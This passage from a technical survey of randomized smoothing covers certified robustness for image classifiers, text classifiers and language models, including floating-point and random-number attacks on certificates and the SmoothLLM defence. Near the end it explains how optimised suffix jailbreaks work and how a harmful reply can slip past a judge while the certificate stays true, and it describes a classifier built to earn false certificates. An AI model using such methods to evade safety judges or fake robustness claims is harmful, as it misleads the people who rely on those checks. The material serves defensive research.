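| Predicted votes (Bhardwaj and colleagues) | 0.4 s | 6.2 s | 6.0% | 48.1% |
| Laplace-bridged | 0.7 s | 10.8 s | 81.1% | – |

The 81.1% is strong evidence against Lin and colleagues' claim that their method preserves formal guarantees. With ordinary sampling, the smoothed classifier without noise training gives a certified correct answer on only 8.4% of test images even at radius 0, so no valid method can certify correct answers for 81.1% of them at radius 0.5. If the radii are instead meant to protect the original, unsmoothed network, Cohen and colleagues' theorem does not apply. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Free* points out that ordinary networks often have almost no accuracy under L2 attacks of size 0.5.

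The linear approximation introduces error before sampling starts. It is reasonable for small changes, but noise of σ = 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 norm of about 28. The confidence bound covers only the error from drawing 100,000 samples from the formula, not the gap between the formula and the network's real votes. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on part of that gap, the error of the Laplace bridge, but only when the scores vary little under noise, and the certified radius doesn't include this error.

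The predicted votes have a milder version of the same problem. With a noise-trained classifier, using them certified almost 7 percentage points more images than ordinary sampling did. Sampling 100,000 copies already gives pA to within a fraction of a percentage point, so most of the difference is probably overestimation.

### Guarantees that hold on average

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, deliberately weaken the guarantee and state by how much. An ordinary smoothing certificate is pointwise, meaning it applies to each individual input, whereas theirs is marginal, meaning it holds on average over inputs but not necessarily for any particular one.

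ProxC replaces the compute-intensive certificate with a proxy, a test that takes little compute. A simple proxy approves an input when the classifier's top score exceeds a threshold. A false approval occurs when the proxy approves an input that an attacker has altered enough to change the prediction. ProxC sets the threshold so that, on average, false approvals make up at most a chosen share of all future inputs (5% in the ImageNet experiment).

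To find the threshold, the user needs a calibration set of unlabelled images from the same source as the future clean inputs. In the standard version, the user computes an ordinary smoothing certificate once for each calibration image to identify approvals that might be unsafe, then raises the threshold until few enough of these approvals remain.

An attacker will alter future inputs but not the calibration images, so the limit on the calibration set has to be stricter than 5%. The formula from Cohen and colleagues' proof gives the adjustment. For a smoothed probability, a change of size r can raise 5% to at most

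Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) + r/σ).

A 5% limit under attack requires a limit of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ) without an attack, which is 2.7% when r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5. In the simplest version of the calculation, a user with 999 calibration images would have to raise the threshold until at most 26 possibly unsafe approvals remained.

The table shows the results for a ResNet on ImageNet with these settings. The certified share includes every input that receives a certificate, whether or not its label is correct.

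| Method | Guarantee | Certified share | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing, 2,000 copies | Pointwise | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | Marginal | 56.1% | 51 |
| Proxy, then smoothing if the proxy rejects | Marginal | 72.4% | 829 |

The proxy needs one run, and finding the winning class takes the other 50. The full procedure therefore reduces computation by a factor of 39. Zargarbashi and colleagues report a factor of 1,950, but that covers only the certification step. Falling back on ordinary smoothing after a rejection restores the certified share but cuts the factor to 2.4. The radius, 0.14, is small, and the proxy's advantage is largest at small radii.

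The 5% limit applies to false approvals as a share of all inputs, including those the proxy rejects. With 56% of inputs approved, false approvals could make up almost 9% of the approved ones. The limit also does not apply separately to each class. If one class makes up 5% of the inputs, the proxy could wrongly approve every image in it without breaking the guarantee. The limit holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold with a false approval rate above 5%. The guarantee no longer applies if future inputs come from a different source than the calibration images.

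## 2019–2026: what a probabilistic guarantee covers

The guarantee of ordinary smoothing holds for each input separately, unlike the marginal guarantee of Zargarbashi and colleagues. For any given input, CERTIFY returns a false certificate with probability at most α, usually 0.1%.

### What α = 0.001 means

A certificate can be false only because of the random noise that CERTIFY draws. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any fixed input, at least 99.9% of the possible noise draws lead CERTIFY either to abstain or to return a class and radius that are correct for the smoothed classifier. Once the noise is drawn, the certificate is either true or false. Voráček notes that a confidence interval gives no guarantee about an individual estimate once it has been computed.

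The 0.1% applies to the inputs that the user tries to certify, not to the certificates that CERTIFY issues. Suppose the user tries 10,000 inputs on which the base classifier splits its answers exactly evenly between two classes. No radius is valid for any of them, but CERTIFY could still issue up to ten certificates on average, and all of them would be false.

A false certificate usually overstates the radius only slightly. With 100,000 copies and a true pA of 0.9, even a one-in-a-million lucky sample would raise the returned radius only from the true 1.28σ to 1.29σ. An attacker could exploit the excess only if the smoothed classifier's answer changed between the true and returned radii, which it probably does not for most networks.

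### Certifying many inputs

If a user certifies 1,000 inputs at α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates is at most one. The chance of at least one could be as high as 63% if the errors are independent. To keep the chance of any error in the whole set below 0.1%, the user can divide α by 1,000 and certify each input at one in a million. This is the Bonferroni correction, and it costs little:

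| α per input | Unanimous vote, 100,000 copies | 90% of the vote, 100,000 copies | Copies needed to certify 3.81σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3.81σ | 1.26σ | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.64σ | 1.26σ | 200,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.53σ | 1.25σ | 300,000 |

The allowance for sampling error grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, or more slowly still when the vote is not close to unanimous. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to α. The choice of α matters more when the sample is small. With 100 copies, lowering α from 0.001 to one in a million cuts the largest possible radius from 1.50σ to 1.13σ.

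The correction works only if the user counts every attempt. Running CERTIFY ten times on the same image and keeping the largest radius would raise the chance of a false certificate to as much as 1%.

False certificates also affect the accuracies in the research literature. The certified accuracy that researchers report relies on CERTIFY's output, so Cohen and colleagues call it approximate. The true certified accuracy is the share of test images on which the smoothed classifier really is correct and constant within the stated radius. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − ρ, the true figure is at least

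(A − α − √(2α(1−α) ln(1/ρ) / m) − ln(1/ρ) / (3m)) / (1 − α),

where A is the approximate figure and m is the number of test images. For their 49% at radius 0.5, with 500 images and α = ρ = 0.001, this gives 48.0%. The error from testing only 500 photographs is about 4 percentage points, so it matters more. The approximate figure can also be too low, because CERTIFY abstains on some images that are in fact robust or returns too small a radius for them.

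### Deterministic proofs also have to deal with rounding

Deterministic verification has no sampling error, but rounding in computer arithmetic can invalidate its proofs. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) compares how much this matters for different methods. In networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant, the rounding errors are around 10⁻⁸ and the layers barely magnify them. For verifiers based on mixed integer programs or logical solvers, earlier researchers had shown that rounding can produce false certificates. Developers can adapt these verifiers to allow for rounding, and often do.

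A verifier that accounts for rounding gives a stronger guarantee than smoothing at any α. One that ignores rounding may be no safer than smoothing at α = 10⁻⁹, because nobody has bounded its chance of error. Smoothing's proof also assumes exact arithmetic, and Voráček and Hein found that the usual way of adding noise can invalidate it.

### A classifier built to get false certificates

Computers normally store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and they round the result of each addition. Adding noise to a pixel value therefore loses some digits, and the results that can occur depend on the original value. To test whether a number x could be a noisy copy of a known value a, a program can subtract a, add it back and check whether the result is exactly x. Voráček and Hein used this test as a base classifier:

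F(x) = 1 if (x ⊖ a) ⊕ a = x, and 0 otherwise,

where ⊖ and ⊕ are subtraction and addition with rounding. With exact arithmetic, F would always return 1. On a computer, with a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5, it returned 1 for all 100,000 noisy copies of a but for only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. The standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around a. But 0 is only 0.82 away, and the smoothed classifier gives a different answer there.

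The proof by Cohen and colleagues relies on overlap between the noisy copies of an image and those of an altered version. Rounding can remove almost all of this overlap in a large image. Voráček and Hein considered a CIFAR-10 image in which at least 1,536 of the 3,072 values are not close to black. An attacker can change these values by at most 2/255 so that each noisy value has at most a 99% chance of being one that the altered image could also produce. The chance that the altered image could produce all of them is at most 0.99^1536, or about two in ten million. The votes on the original image therefore carry almost no information about the altered one. Lowering α or adding copies doesn't help, because the error comes from converting the votes to a radius, not from counting them.

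Voráček and Hein also built a classifier for CIFAR-10, with the ten classes merged into two. The standard procedure certified all 1,000 test images they used at radius 3, although a change of size 1 or less could alter the classifier's answer on each one. They warn that a dishonest company with a leaked test set could hide such a classifier inside a normal network, which would then get excellent certificates on the test set and behave normally on everything else.

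### The repair and its cost

Their repair avoids adding noise in floating-point arithmetic:

1. Set up a grid of whole brightness steps that extends well below black and well above white.
2. Use exact arithmetic to calculate the probability that Gaussian noise, rounded to the grid, gives each grid value.
3. Draw the noisy pixel values directly from these probabilities, using random 64-bit integers.
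4. Classify the noisy images and count the votes as usual.

Rounding to the grid counts as part of the base classifier, so the original theorem applies. In the example above, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of only 0.6, which is correct because the answer does not change until a distance of 0.82.

With 10,000 copies of each ImageNet photograph, drawing new noise in this way for every photograph raised the time per image from 8.65 to 129 seconds. Using the same noise for all the photographs cut this to 8.67 seconds. Each certificate is still valid at its own α, but errors on different images are no longer independent, so one unlucky draw could affect many images. The Bonferroni correction still holds because it doesn't require independence. The noise must stay secret until the images are fixed, because an attacker who knew it could search for an image on which the vote is misleading.

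For ordinary networks, the repair made almost no difference to certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, for example, both procedures certified 50.2% of images at radius 0.5. So there is no sign that rounding has distorted published results, though Voráček and Hein note that a lack of counterexamples is not proof. They could not reproduce an earlier rounding attack by Jin and colleagues on smoothed classifiers. That attack seemed to count any change in a simple majority vote as a success, even though a close vote can change by chance.

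The proof also requires the base classifier to treat each noisy copy independently of earlier ones. Voráček and Hein give the example of a classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and another afterwards. It would pass certification and then change its answer. A customer who certifies a commercial service through queries, as Salman and colleagues did, cannot rule this out.

### Bad random numbers

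The repair assumes that the computer can generate truly random bits, but in practice a software generator computes a sequence that only looks random. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, showed that an attacker who tampers with the generator can distort robustness estimates. Replacing the Gaussian noise with another distribution distorted the estimates considerably but was fairly easy to detect. A subtler attack changed one bit in every 64 inside the generator. It distorted the estimates by a factor of up to 81, and the altered generator still passed the randomness tests recommended by NIST, the US standards institute, with their default settings.

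This attack requires access to the software that produces the certificates, so it matters less to users who control their own systems than to those who accept certificates from someone else. The latter could recompute a sample of the certificates with a generator they trust.

### The certified answer can be wrong

Even with perfect noise and a tiny α, a certificate guarantees only that the smoothed classifier's prediction is constant within the certified radius, not that it is correct. When Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet with 10,000 noisy copies of each image at σ = 0.25, it gave the wrong label for 30% of images. Almost all of these wrong labels were the smoothed classifier's actual predictions, so CERTIFY could return a positive radius for many of them. Certified accuracy does not count these cases, but a user with a new image has no correct label to check against.

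Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same class 75% of the time for every input. Smoothing would certify this classifier to a radius of 0.67σ at every input.

A certificate also covers only one input and one threat model. Cullen and colleagues say that norm-based certificates are unlikely to cover attacks that rotate or shift an image. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks on the model itself, such as planting hidden behaviour during training.

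### Forcing an abstention

An attacker who moves an image almost to the edge of the certified radius can make the vote so close that PREDICT abstains. The number of noisy copies in the vote determines how near the edge the image must be for this to happen.

A change of size r can lower the winning class's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ). Suppose all the other votes go to a single rival and α is 0.001. With 1,000 copies, PREDICT will answer at least 99.9% of the time if the share stays above about 60%, which it does for all changes up to R − 0.25σ. With 100 copies, the share has to stay above about 80%, so the limit falls to R − 0.84σ. For an image with σ = 0.5 and a certified radius R of 1.15, PREDICT therefore answers this reliably for changes up to about 1.02 with 1,000 copies, but only up to 0.73 with 100.

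This matters when abstaining is harmful. For example, if a platform lets an image through whenever its filter abstains, an attacker only needs to make the filter abstain.

### Certifying an image that may already be altered

In experiments, researchers certify clean test images and ask what an attacker could do to them. A deployed classifier receives an image x′ that an attacker may already have altered, so the certificate describes the area around x′ rather than around the original.

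Suppose CERTIFY returns a class with radius R′ for x′, and the user assumes that any attack changed the image by at most ε in L2 norm. If R′ is larger than ε, the original image lies inside the certified ball, so the smoothed classifier gives it the same class. The user still doesn't know whether anyone altered the image, but knows that an alteration within the limit did not change the answer. If R′ is smaller than ε, the user cannot rule out that an alteration changed the answer.

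An attacker can make this check fail without changing the answer. Because the smoothed classifier's Lipschitz constant is known, a change of size ε can reduce an image's radius R by at most ε. Leaving aside sampling error, the check is therefore certain to pass only if R was more than 2ε before the change. The σ = 0.5 classifier of Cohen and colleagues certified 46% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. Against an attacker limited to 0.5, it keeps the correct answer on at least 46% of images, but the user can count on confirming this from the received image for only about 37%.

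### Is a certified radius a security measure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may at present provide "more security theater than actual security". The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that the model classifies differently. Papers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which assumes that the certified input is clean and correctly classified. But an adversarial example can have a certificate too, and the nearest input with a different class may then be the clean original. Users who hear the word "guarantee" may also drop other safeguards. Cullen and colleagues argue that the only reliable information a user can act on is that an input has no certificate.

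That claim is too strong if the user can limit the size of the attack. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction then stays constant, and comparing R′ with ε relies on this. If an adversarial example's certified radius exceeds ε, no change of size ε or less could have produced it from a correctly classified image.

ε is hard to justify because the user never sees the original image and an attacker need not stay within the limit. A change of L2 size 3.0, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 photograph, moves each value by only about two brightness steps out of 255. Few people would notice it, but Carlini and colleagues' method certified only 13% of ImageNet images at that radius. The certified radius is therefore weak protection as a check on individual uploads.

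The argument is weaker against certified accuracy on a test set, where the labels are known and the images are clean. A developer can use certified accuracy to compare two classifiers without relying on any particular attack.

Cullen and colleagues also object that certificates help attackers. In *Et Tu Certifications*, they report that an attacker who knows the certified radius can skip the region where no adversarial example exists and use the certificates to find smaller successful changes outside it. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Secrecy offers little protection against an attacker who has a copy of the base classifier, because they can run it on noisy images and calculate the radius.

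## 2020–2025: smoothing text classifiers

Certificates for images measure an attack by how far it moves the pixel values. Text is instead a sequence of words from a fixed vocabulary, and adding 0.3 to a word does not produce another word. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *RS-Del* about program files, which are sequences of bytes. An Lp ball around a file would include sequences with fractional bytes, which no file can contain. Researchers therefore needed other kinds of noise for text, and each kind protects against different edits.

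### Noise on word embeddings

A language model's first layer replaces each word with an embedding, a list of numbers that is usually similar for words with similar uses. Adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings and applying Cohen and colleagues' formula gives a valid L2 radius, but almost none of the points inside that radius is the embedding of a word. An attacker who types a text can only replace one word's embedding with another's. Suppose the embedding of "good" is at distance 5 from the nearest other word's embedding, and the certified radius is 2. The certificate then doesn't cover replacing "good" with any other word.

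It also handles insertions badly, because an inserted word shifts every later word by one position. "The film was good" and "Honestly the film was good" share four words but differ at every position, so this one-word edit produces a large L2 distance.

### Swapping words for related ones

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses random word substitutions as the noise. The attacker may replace every word in the text, but only with synonyms from a fixed table. Two words count as synonyms if their embeddings point in nearly the same direction. To smooth the classifier, the defender replaces each word at random with one from a wider set, which contains up to 100 of the closest words connected to the original by a chain of synonyms.

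The certificate depends on how much these sets overlap. Suppose the attacker replaces "film" with "movie", and 98 of the 100 possible replacements for "film" are also possible replacements for "movie". The overlap is 0.98, and the attack makes a difference only in the remaining 2% of draws. For several words the overlaps multiply, and the vote share of any class can change by at most

1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ,

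where q is the smallest overlap between a word's replacement set and that of any of its synonyms. If a text has ten words with an overlap of 0.98 each, the attacker can shift the vote by at most 18 percentage points. With two classes, the winner then needs more than 68% of the votes for a certificate.

In a review of 200 words, even small losses like these would add up to far more than half the vote. Long texts can still get certificates because some overlaps are exactly 1. If a chain of synonyms contains fewer than 100 words, every word in it gets the same replacement set, so the noisy copies follow the same distribution whichever of these words the text originally contained.

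The researchers applied the method to BERT, a pretrained language model, after fine-tuning only its top layer on randomly rewritten texts. The smoothed model certified 87.35% of IMDB film reviews against any combination of listed swaps. Ordinary BERT labelled 91% correctly without an attack and 20.1% under one published attack. On a set of Amazon reviews, a smaller network certified 24.92%, compared with 14% for the best deterministic method. The size of the replacement sets matters in the same way as the noise level for images. With the smaller network on IMDB, sets of 20 words certified 65.6% of reviews, sets of 100 certified 81.2%, and sets of 1,000 certified 65.1%.

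The guarantee fails if the attacker uses a word outside the table. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, object that a defender cannot know the attacker's table in advance. Published attacks also misspell words or have a language model propose replacements that fit the sentence.

### Hiding most of the words

RanMASK, which first circulated in 2021, needs no synonym table. It replaces a random share of the words with a blank marker, classifies the remaining text, and takes a majority vote over many such copies. The certificate covers replacing up to a certain number of words with anything, including misspellings and nonsense. It does not cover insertions, because masking preserves a text's length, so a masked copy of a 101-word text can never match a masked copy of a 100-word text.

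An attack matters only if at least one changed word survives the masking. Suppose a text has h words, each copy keeps k of them, and the attacker changes d words. If all the changed words are hidden, the masked copy of the attacked text is identical to that of the original, and the base classifier gives the same answer. The chance that at least one changed word survives is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

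where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from h. In the worst case, every copy with a surviving changed word switches from the winning class to a rival. The winning class therefore keeps at least pA − Δ of the vote, and the prediction is safe if this is above one half.

The table applies the formula to a text of 100 words with 10 kept in each copy.

| Changed words | Chance that at least one survives | Vote left if pA = 0.95 | Vote left if the vote is unanimous |
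|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 41.6% | 53.4% | 58.4% |
| 6 | 47.8% | 47.2% | 52.2% |
| 7 | 53.3% | 41.7% | 46.7% |
| 20 | 90.5% | 4.5% | 9.5% |

With pA = 0.95, the certificate covers five changed words, and even a unanimous vote certifies at most six. To certify 20 changed words, the defender would have to keep only three words in each copy and still win more than 99% of the votes.

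Zeng and colleagues use a less strict bound. An attacker can only take votes that the winning class already had, so they multiply Δ by a factor β. Among the copies in which a changed word survives, β is the share that had voted for the winner. They estimate β by averaging over randomly chosen positions and find that it is almost equal to pA. But an attacker chooses the positions, and would prefer words the classifier relies on. With pA = 0.90 in the example above, setting β = 0.90 certifies five changed words, with 52.5% of the vote left. The strict bound leaves 48.4%, too little to certify them. If the copies containing at least one of those five words had all voted for the winner, an attack could succeed and the certificate would be false.

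The experiments used RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, fine-tuned on masked text. On AG News, which contains news items sorted by topic, the classifier was 91.1% accurate with 90% of the words hidden, and the reported median certificate was five words. On SST2, which contains sentences labelled as positive or negative, the median certificate was two words with 70% or 80% hidden, and accuracy fell about ten points below its best. With 90% hidden, training failed and accuracy was 49.6%, no better than guessing. The sentiment of a sentence can depend on a single word such as "love", which is hidden in most copies at that rate, whereas many words in a news item indicate its topic.

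The reported medians appear to be one word too high. With 40% of the words hidden, a changed word stays visible in about 60% of the copies, so even a unanimous vote cannot certify one word, but the published table lists one word at this rate. The procedure raises the number of changed words until the test fails, then returns the number at which it failed instead of the last one that passed. Correcting this would lower the medians to four words on AG News and one on SST2.

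These experiments also allowed a failure probability of α = 0.05 per text, 50 times the usual value for images, although with 5,000 copies a stricter value would have weakened the certificates only slightly.

### Deleting words instead of hiding them

Huang and colleagues extended certification beyond replacements by deleting elements without leaving a blank. Their method, RS-Del, deletes each element of a sequence independently with a fixed probability, p_del, and takes a vote over the base classifier's predictions on the shortened copies. The certificate is stated in edit distance, the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another.

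Noise can protect against insertions without inserting words itself, as long as it makes the noisy copies of the original and attacked texts overlap. If an attacker inserts a word and the noise deletes it, what remains is a random selection from the original text. The same holds for a replaced word if the noise deletes the old word from copies of the original and the new one from copies of the attacked text.

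The method of proof that Cohen and colleagues used for Gaussian noise is intractable for edit distance. Huang and colleagues instead compare the two texts through their longest common subsequence, the longest series of elements that both contain in the same order. Suppose the attacker replaces r words. The chance that the noise deletes all r of them is p_del^r, and in that case the remaining selection has the same distribution for both texts. The winning class therefore keeps at least

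pA − (1 − p_del^r)

of the vote. The researchers proved that this bound holds for any mixture of r insertions, deletions and substitutions. Requiring the result to be at least one half gives the certified radius,

r = log(1.5 − pA) / log(p_del), rounded down.

With p_del = 0.9 and pA = 0.95, the radius is five edits, and with a unanimous vote it is six. These radii match those for masking with 10 of 100 words kept, but they also cover insertions and deletions.

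Huang and colleagues tested the method on malware detection, where attackers often add or change bytes in a harmful program without affecting what it does. The base classifier was MalConv, a network that reads a program file's raw bytes. On one collection of Windows files, deleting 99.5% of the bytes lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 96.5%. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 91% against any 128 byte edits. For comparison, when the researchers ran a standard set of hand-written detection rules on a sample of files, 83% of the matches were each triggered by fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could avoid most of them with fewer than 128 edits.

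The median radius was 137 bytes, just below the 138 that a unanimous vote can certify at this deletion rate. At each of the other five rates tested, from 90% to 99.9%, the median was also within 1% of the maximum for that rate. The classifier was thus nearly unanimous on more than half of the files, so the deletion rate determined the median radius. Raising the deletion rate to 99.9% increased the median to 688 bytes but lowered accuracy to 83.7%. Accuracy fell more on a second collection, from 98.9% to 86.9% at a deletion rate of 99%.

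Huang and colleagues also let the vote threshold differ between the two classes, since attackers want harmful files to look harmless and rarely the reverse. This raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without lowering accuracy. By the formula for the bound, a radius that large requires that about 5% of the votes be enough to flag a file.

They also ran six published attacks with no limit on the number of edits. Four succeeded less often against the smoothed classifier than against the ordinary one. These attacks mostly made far more edits than the certificates cover.

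### Separate noise for each kind of edit

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, returned to embeddings and gave each of four edits its own noise:

- **Synonym swaps:** random swaps in which closer synonyms come up more often.
- **Reordering:** a random rearrangement of the words.
- **Insertion:** Gaussian noise on the embeddings.
- **Deletion:** setting the embeddings of randomly chosen words to zero.

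The method pads every text to a fixed length with blank entries at the end, so inserting a word means turning a blank into that word and moving it into place. The certificate therefore treats every edit as a rearrangement combined with a change of embeddings, which solves the problem of shifted positions. SAFER treats all synonyms as equally likely, which the researchers considered unrealistic, so they gave closer synonyms a higher probability.

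Across three datasets and two models, they report an average certified accuracy of 81.7%. This average is not for a fixed number of changed words, so it cannot be compared with the medians for masking or deletion. The size of a change in embedding space depends on which word the attacker chooses, so a certificate may cover inserting one word but not another. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) argue that such certificates typically do not cover even a single arbitrary edit.

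### Deleting more from longer texts

Their own method adapts the deletion rate of RS-Del to the length of the text. A 1,000-word email can lose 97% of its words and still leave about 30 to classify, but a 30-word review would be left with one. AdaptDel sets the rate to

max(p_min, 1 − k / length),

where p_min is a minimum rate and k is the average number of words to keep. In one experiment p_min was 0.9 and k was 27. A text of 270 words or fewer loses 90% of its words on average, and a text of 1,000 words loses 97.3%. By the formula for fixed-rate deletion, a unanimous vote at 97.3% would certify about 25 edits instead of six.

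That formula is not valid here, because inserting a word changes the text's length and therefore its deletion rate. Using it anyway would repeat the mistake that invalidated several image certificates with a separate noise level for each input. Huang and colleagues derived a new bound that allows the two texts to have different deletion rates. Because the rate depends only on length, the algorithm can check each combination of insertion, deletion and substitution counts instead of every possible text. The check adds less than 5% to the running time.

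A second version, AdaptDel+, divides the training texts into groups by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group. The table gives the mean certified radius in words, counting misclassified texts as zero. Masking and fixed deletion both removed 90% of the words. The masking certificates cover only replacements. The failure probability was again 0.05.

| Task | Average length | Masking | Fixed deletion | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
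|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 134 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| IMDB reviews, two classes | 231 | 2.33 | 2.35 | 2.86 | 2.77 |
| Spam detection | 228 | 5.09 | 5.03 | 6.25 | 12.35 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 4.83 | 4.94 | 5.65 | 10.69 |

The large gains came from AdaptDel+ on spam and unreliable news, where many words can indicate the class. On Yelp, more than half of the reviews had no certificate for even a one-word edit, and smoothing reduced accuracy from 69.3% to about 57%. On spam detection, AdaptDel reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

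Huang and colleagues also report that the number of texts within the certified radius grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude, which corresponds to only about four or five more edits. Each additional edit multiplies the number of reachable texts by several million, because the attacker can choose among many positions and tens of thousands of words.

Deletion also takes less computation than masking, because the base classifier reads shorter texts. Certifying a news text took 14.6 seconds with masking, 4.8 with fixed deletion and 2.2 with AdaptDel+. AdaptDel did about as well as fixed deletion against five published attacks, so its advantage is in certified robustness.

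### Letting the language model fill the gaps

All these methods trained the base classifier on noisy text, which is impractical for a large language model that the user can only query. Self-denoised smoothing, a 2024 method by Ji and colleagues, has the language model repair the text itself. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, describe it as an extension of masking. For each copy, the procedure is as follows:

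1. Hide a random selection of the words.
2. Have the language model fill in the blanks.
3. Classify the completed text and count the answer as one vote.

The masking certificate still applies as long as the model receives only the masked copy in step 2. If all the changed words are masked, the model receives the same input for the original and the attacked text. The filling-in and classification steps together act as the base classifier, like the denoiser and classifier in denoised smoothing for images.

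The main practical difference from images is that nobody needs to find or train a separate denoiser, because language models already learn to predict missing words. However, masking removes a word completely, so the model can only infer it from the remaining words, whereas Gaussian noise leaves some trace of every pixel, and at low noise levels a denoiser can recover nearly the whole picture. With 90 of 100 words hidden, the model has to fill in most of the text. If the only word that expresses an opinion is hidden, the model has to guess the opinion, and the votes will probably split.

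Even perfect guesses of the hidden words would not raise the six-word limit in the example, because that limit already assumes a unanimous vote. Better guesses can only bring pA closer to 1. An image denoiser faces a similar cap at each noise level, but a denoiser that works well at a higher σ allows a higher cap. The equivalent for text is to hide even more words.

*MaskPure* (2024), which also refills masked text before classifying it, showed little benefit for certificates. With 70% of the words hidden on AG News, its accuracy was 93.1% and its median certificate was two words, compared with 94.5% and two words for RanMASK. *MaskPure* follows RanMASK's certification procedure and reports one certified word even with only 10% of words hidden. At that rate, a changed word stays visible in nine out of ten copies, so these medians are probably one too high as well.

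Wang and colleagues criticise self-denoised smoothing because it does not check whether the words the model fills in fit the context, and because it needs many expensive calls to a large model. Their alternative replaces hidden words with synonyms from a dictionary and discards copies whose meaning differs from that of the largest group. This weakens the proof, because each synonym depends on the word it replaces, so a change to a hidden word can still affect the copy. They also shorten the text to its most informative words before smoothing and calculate the radius for the shortened version. The certificate therefore does not cover edits to the full text that change which words remain.

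### When one word should change the answer

A certificate guarantees that a classifier's label stays the same under small changes to the input, whether or not the label is correct. For text, this guarantee can itself force an error, because replacing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a small change to a photograph rarely alters what it shows. Huang and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat" and "He hates cat". A sentiment classifier certified against any one-word replacement in the first sentence must give both sentences the same label, so at least one label is wrong.

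For a short sentence like this, the correct certified radius against arbitrary replacements is zero, so a larger median certified radius on SST2 would not necessarily mean a better classifier. This problem matters less for classifying news by topic, since the topic rarely depends on one word. It also applies to certificates for generated answers.

Zeng and colleagues' definition of an attack includes only altered texts that human readers would still give the original label. But their bound does not use this condition, so the smoothed classifier returns the same answer for every replacement within the radius, including those after which readers would choose another label.

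Restricting substitutions to synonym sets works better because it excludes most meaning-changing edits from the threat model. Under SAFER's table, "likes" may become "enjoys" but should not become "hates", so the classifier's prediction should usually stay the same. Ye and colleagues adjusted the embeddings to separate opposites before building the table, because opposites occur in similar contexts and can otherwise have similar embeddings.

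The answer is partial because a synonym table ignores context. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a language model changes its judgement when "polite" replaces "thoughtful" in a sentence about an airline's response to delayed flights. They count this as an error, but a reader could reasonably find "polite" weaker praise. Synonym sets also exclude misspellings and insertions, which real attackers use. A certificate that covers those will also cover some edits that ought to change the classifier's answer.

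In malware detection, the danger of the error depends on the class. If an edit disables a malicious program, the smoothed detector may keep flagging the now harmless file. A certificate for a harmless file is more troubling. If it covers 128 bytes, the detector will still classify the file as harmless after an attacker inserts any 128 bytes of code, even malicious code.

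## 2023–2026: smoothing language and vision-language models

Smoothing counts votes, so it needs a fixed list of possible answers, which a chatbot doesn't have. Given 1,000 noisy copies of a question, a chatbot may write 1,000 different replies, so no reply wins the vote. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) have a judge sort each reply into one of a few classes, then certify the class. The classes can be "harmful" and "harmless", the commands a service robot can carry out, or groups of answers that mean the same thing.

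### What the judge adds to the proof

The judge becomes part of the base classifier, as the denoiser did for images, so the proofs still hold. The language model replies to a noisy copy of the prompt, and the judge assigns the reply a class, which counts as one vote. The certificate covers only the class of the reply, so after a small change to the prompt, the system may give a different or worse reply that the judge puts in the same class.

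The classes must be fixed before the vote. A robot's command is already a class, so it hardly needs a judge. Groups of equivalent answers are harder to fix in advance. If a program forms the groups from the replies, an altered prompt may produce different groups, which would make the votes incomparable. A user can avoid this by writing a reference answer first and asking the judge only whether each reply matches it.

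The value of the certificate depends on how reliable the judge is. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, list several kinds of judge in use: a search for a phrase that typically opens a compliant reply, a second language model, a trained classifier, and human readers. When they garbled prompts heavily, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and several judges counted that reply as harmful.

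Errors in the other direction, where the judge labels a harmful reply harmless, matter more. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request, and the certificate guarantees that the judge's "harmless" label survives small changes to the prompt. If an attacker uses such a change to make the model comply and the judge doesn't notice, the label is still "harmless" and the certificate is still true. The certificate rules out only the harmful replies that the judge recognises. A developer with a perfect judge could run it once on every reply and withhold the harmful ones, without smoothing.

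### SmoothLLM and its assumption about attacks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. One common type adds a suffix, a string of seemingly meaningless text that a search program has optimised, to the end of a harmful request. Robey and colleagues found that these suffixes stop working when a few of their characters change. Their defence, SmoothLLM, uses this weakness:

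1. Make N copies of the prompt, usually 20 or fewer, and randomly change q% of the characters in each.
2. Get the model's reply to every copy.
3. Have the judge label each reply as a jailbreak or not, and take the majority.
4. Return one of the replies that agree with the majority.

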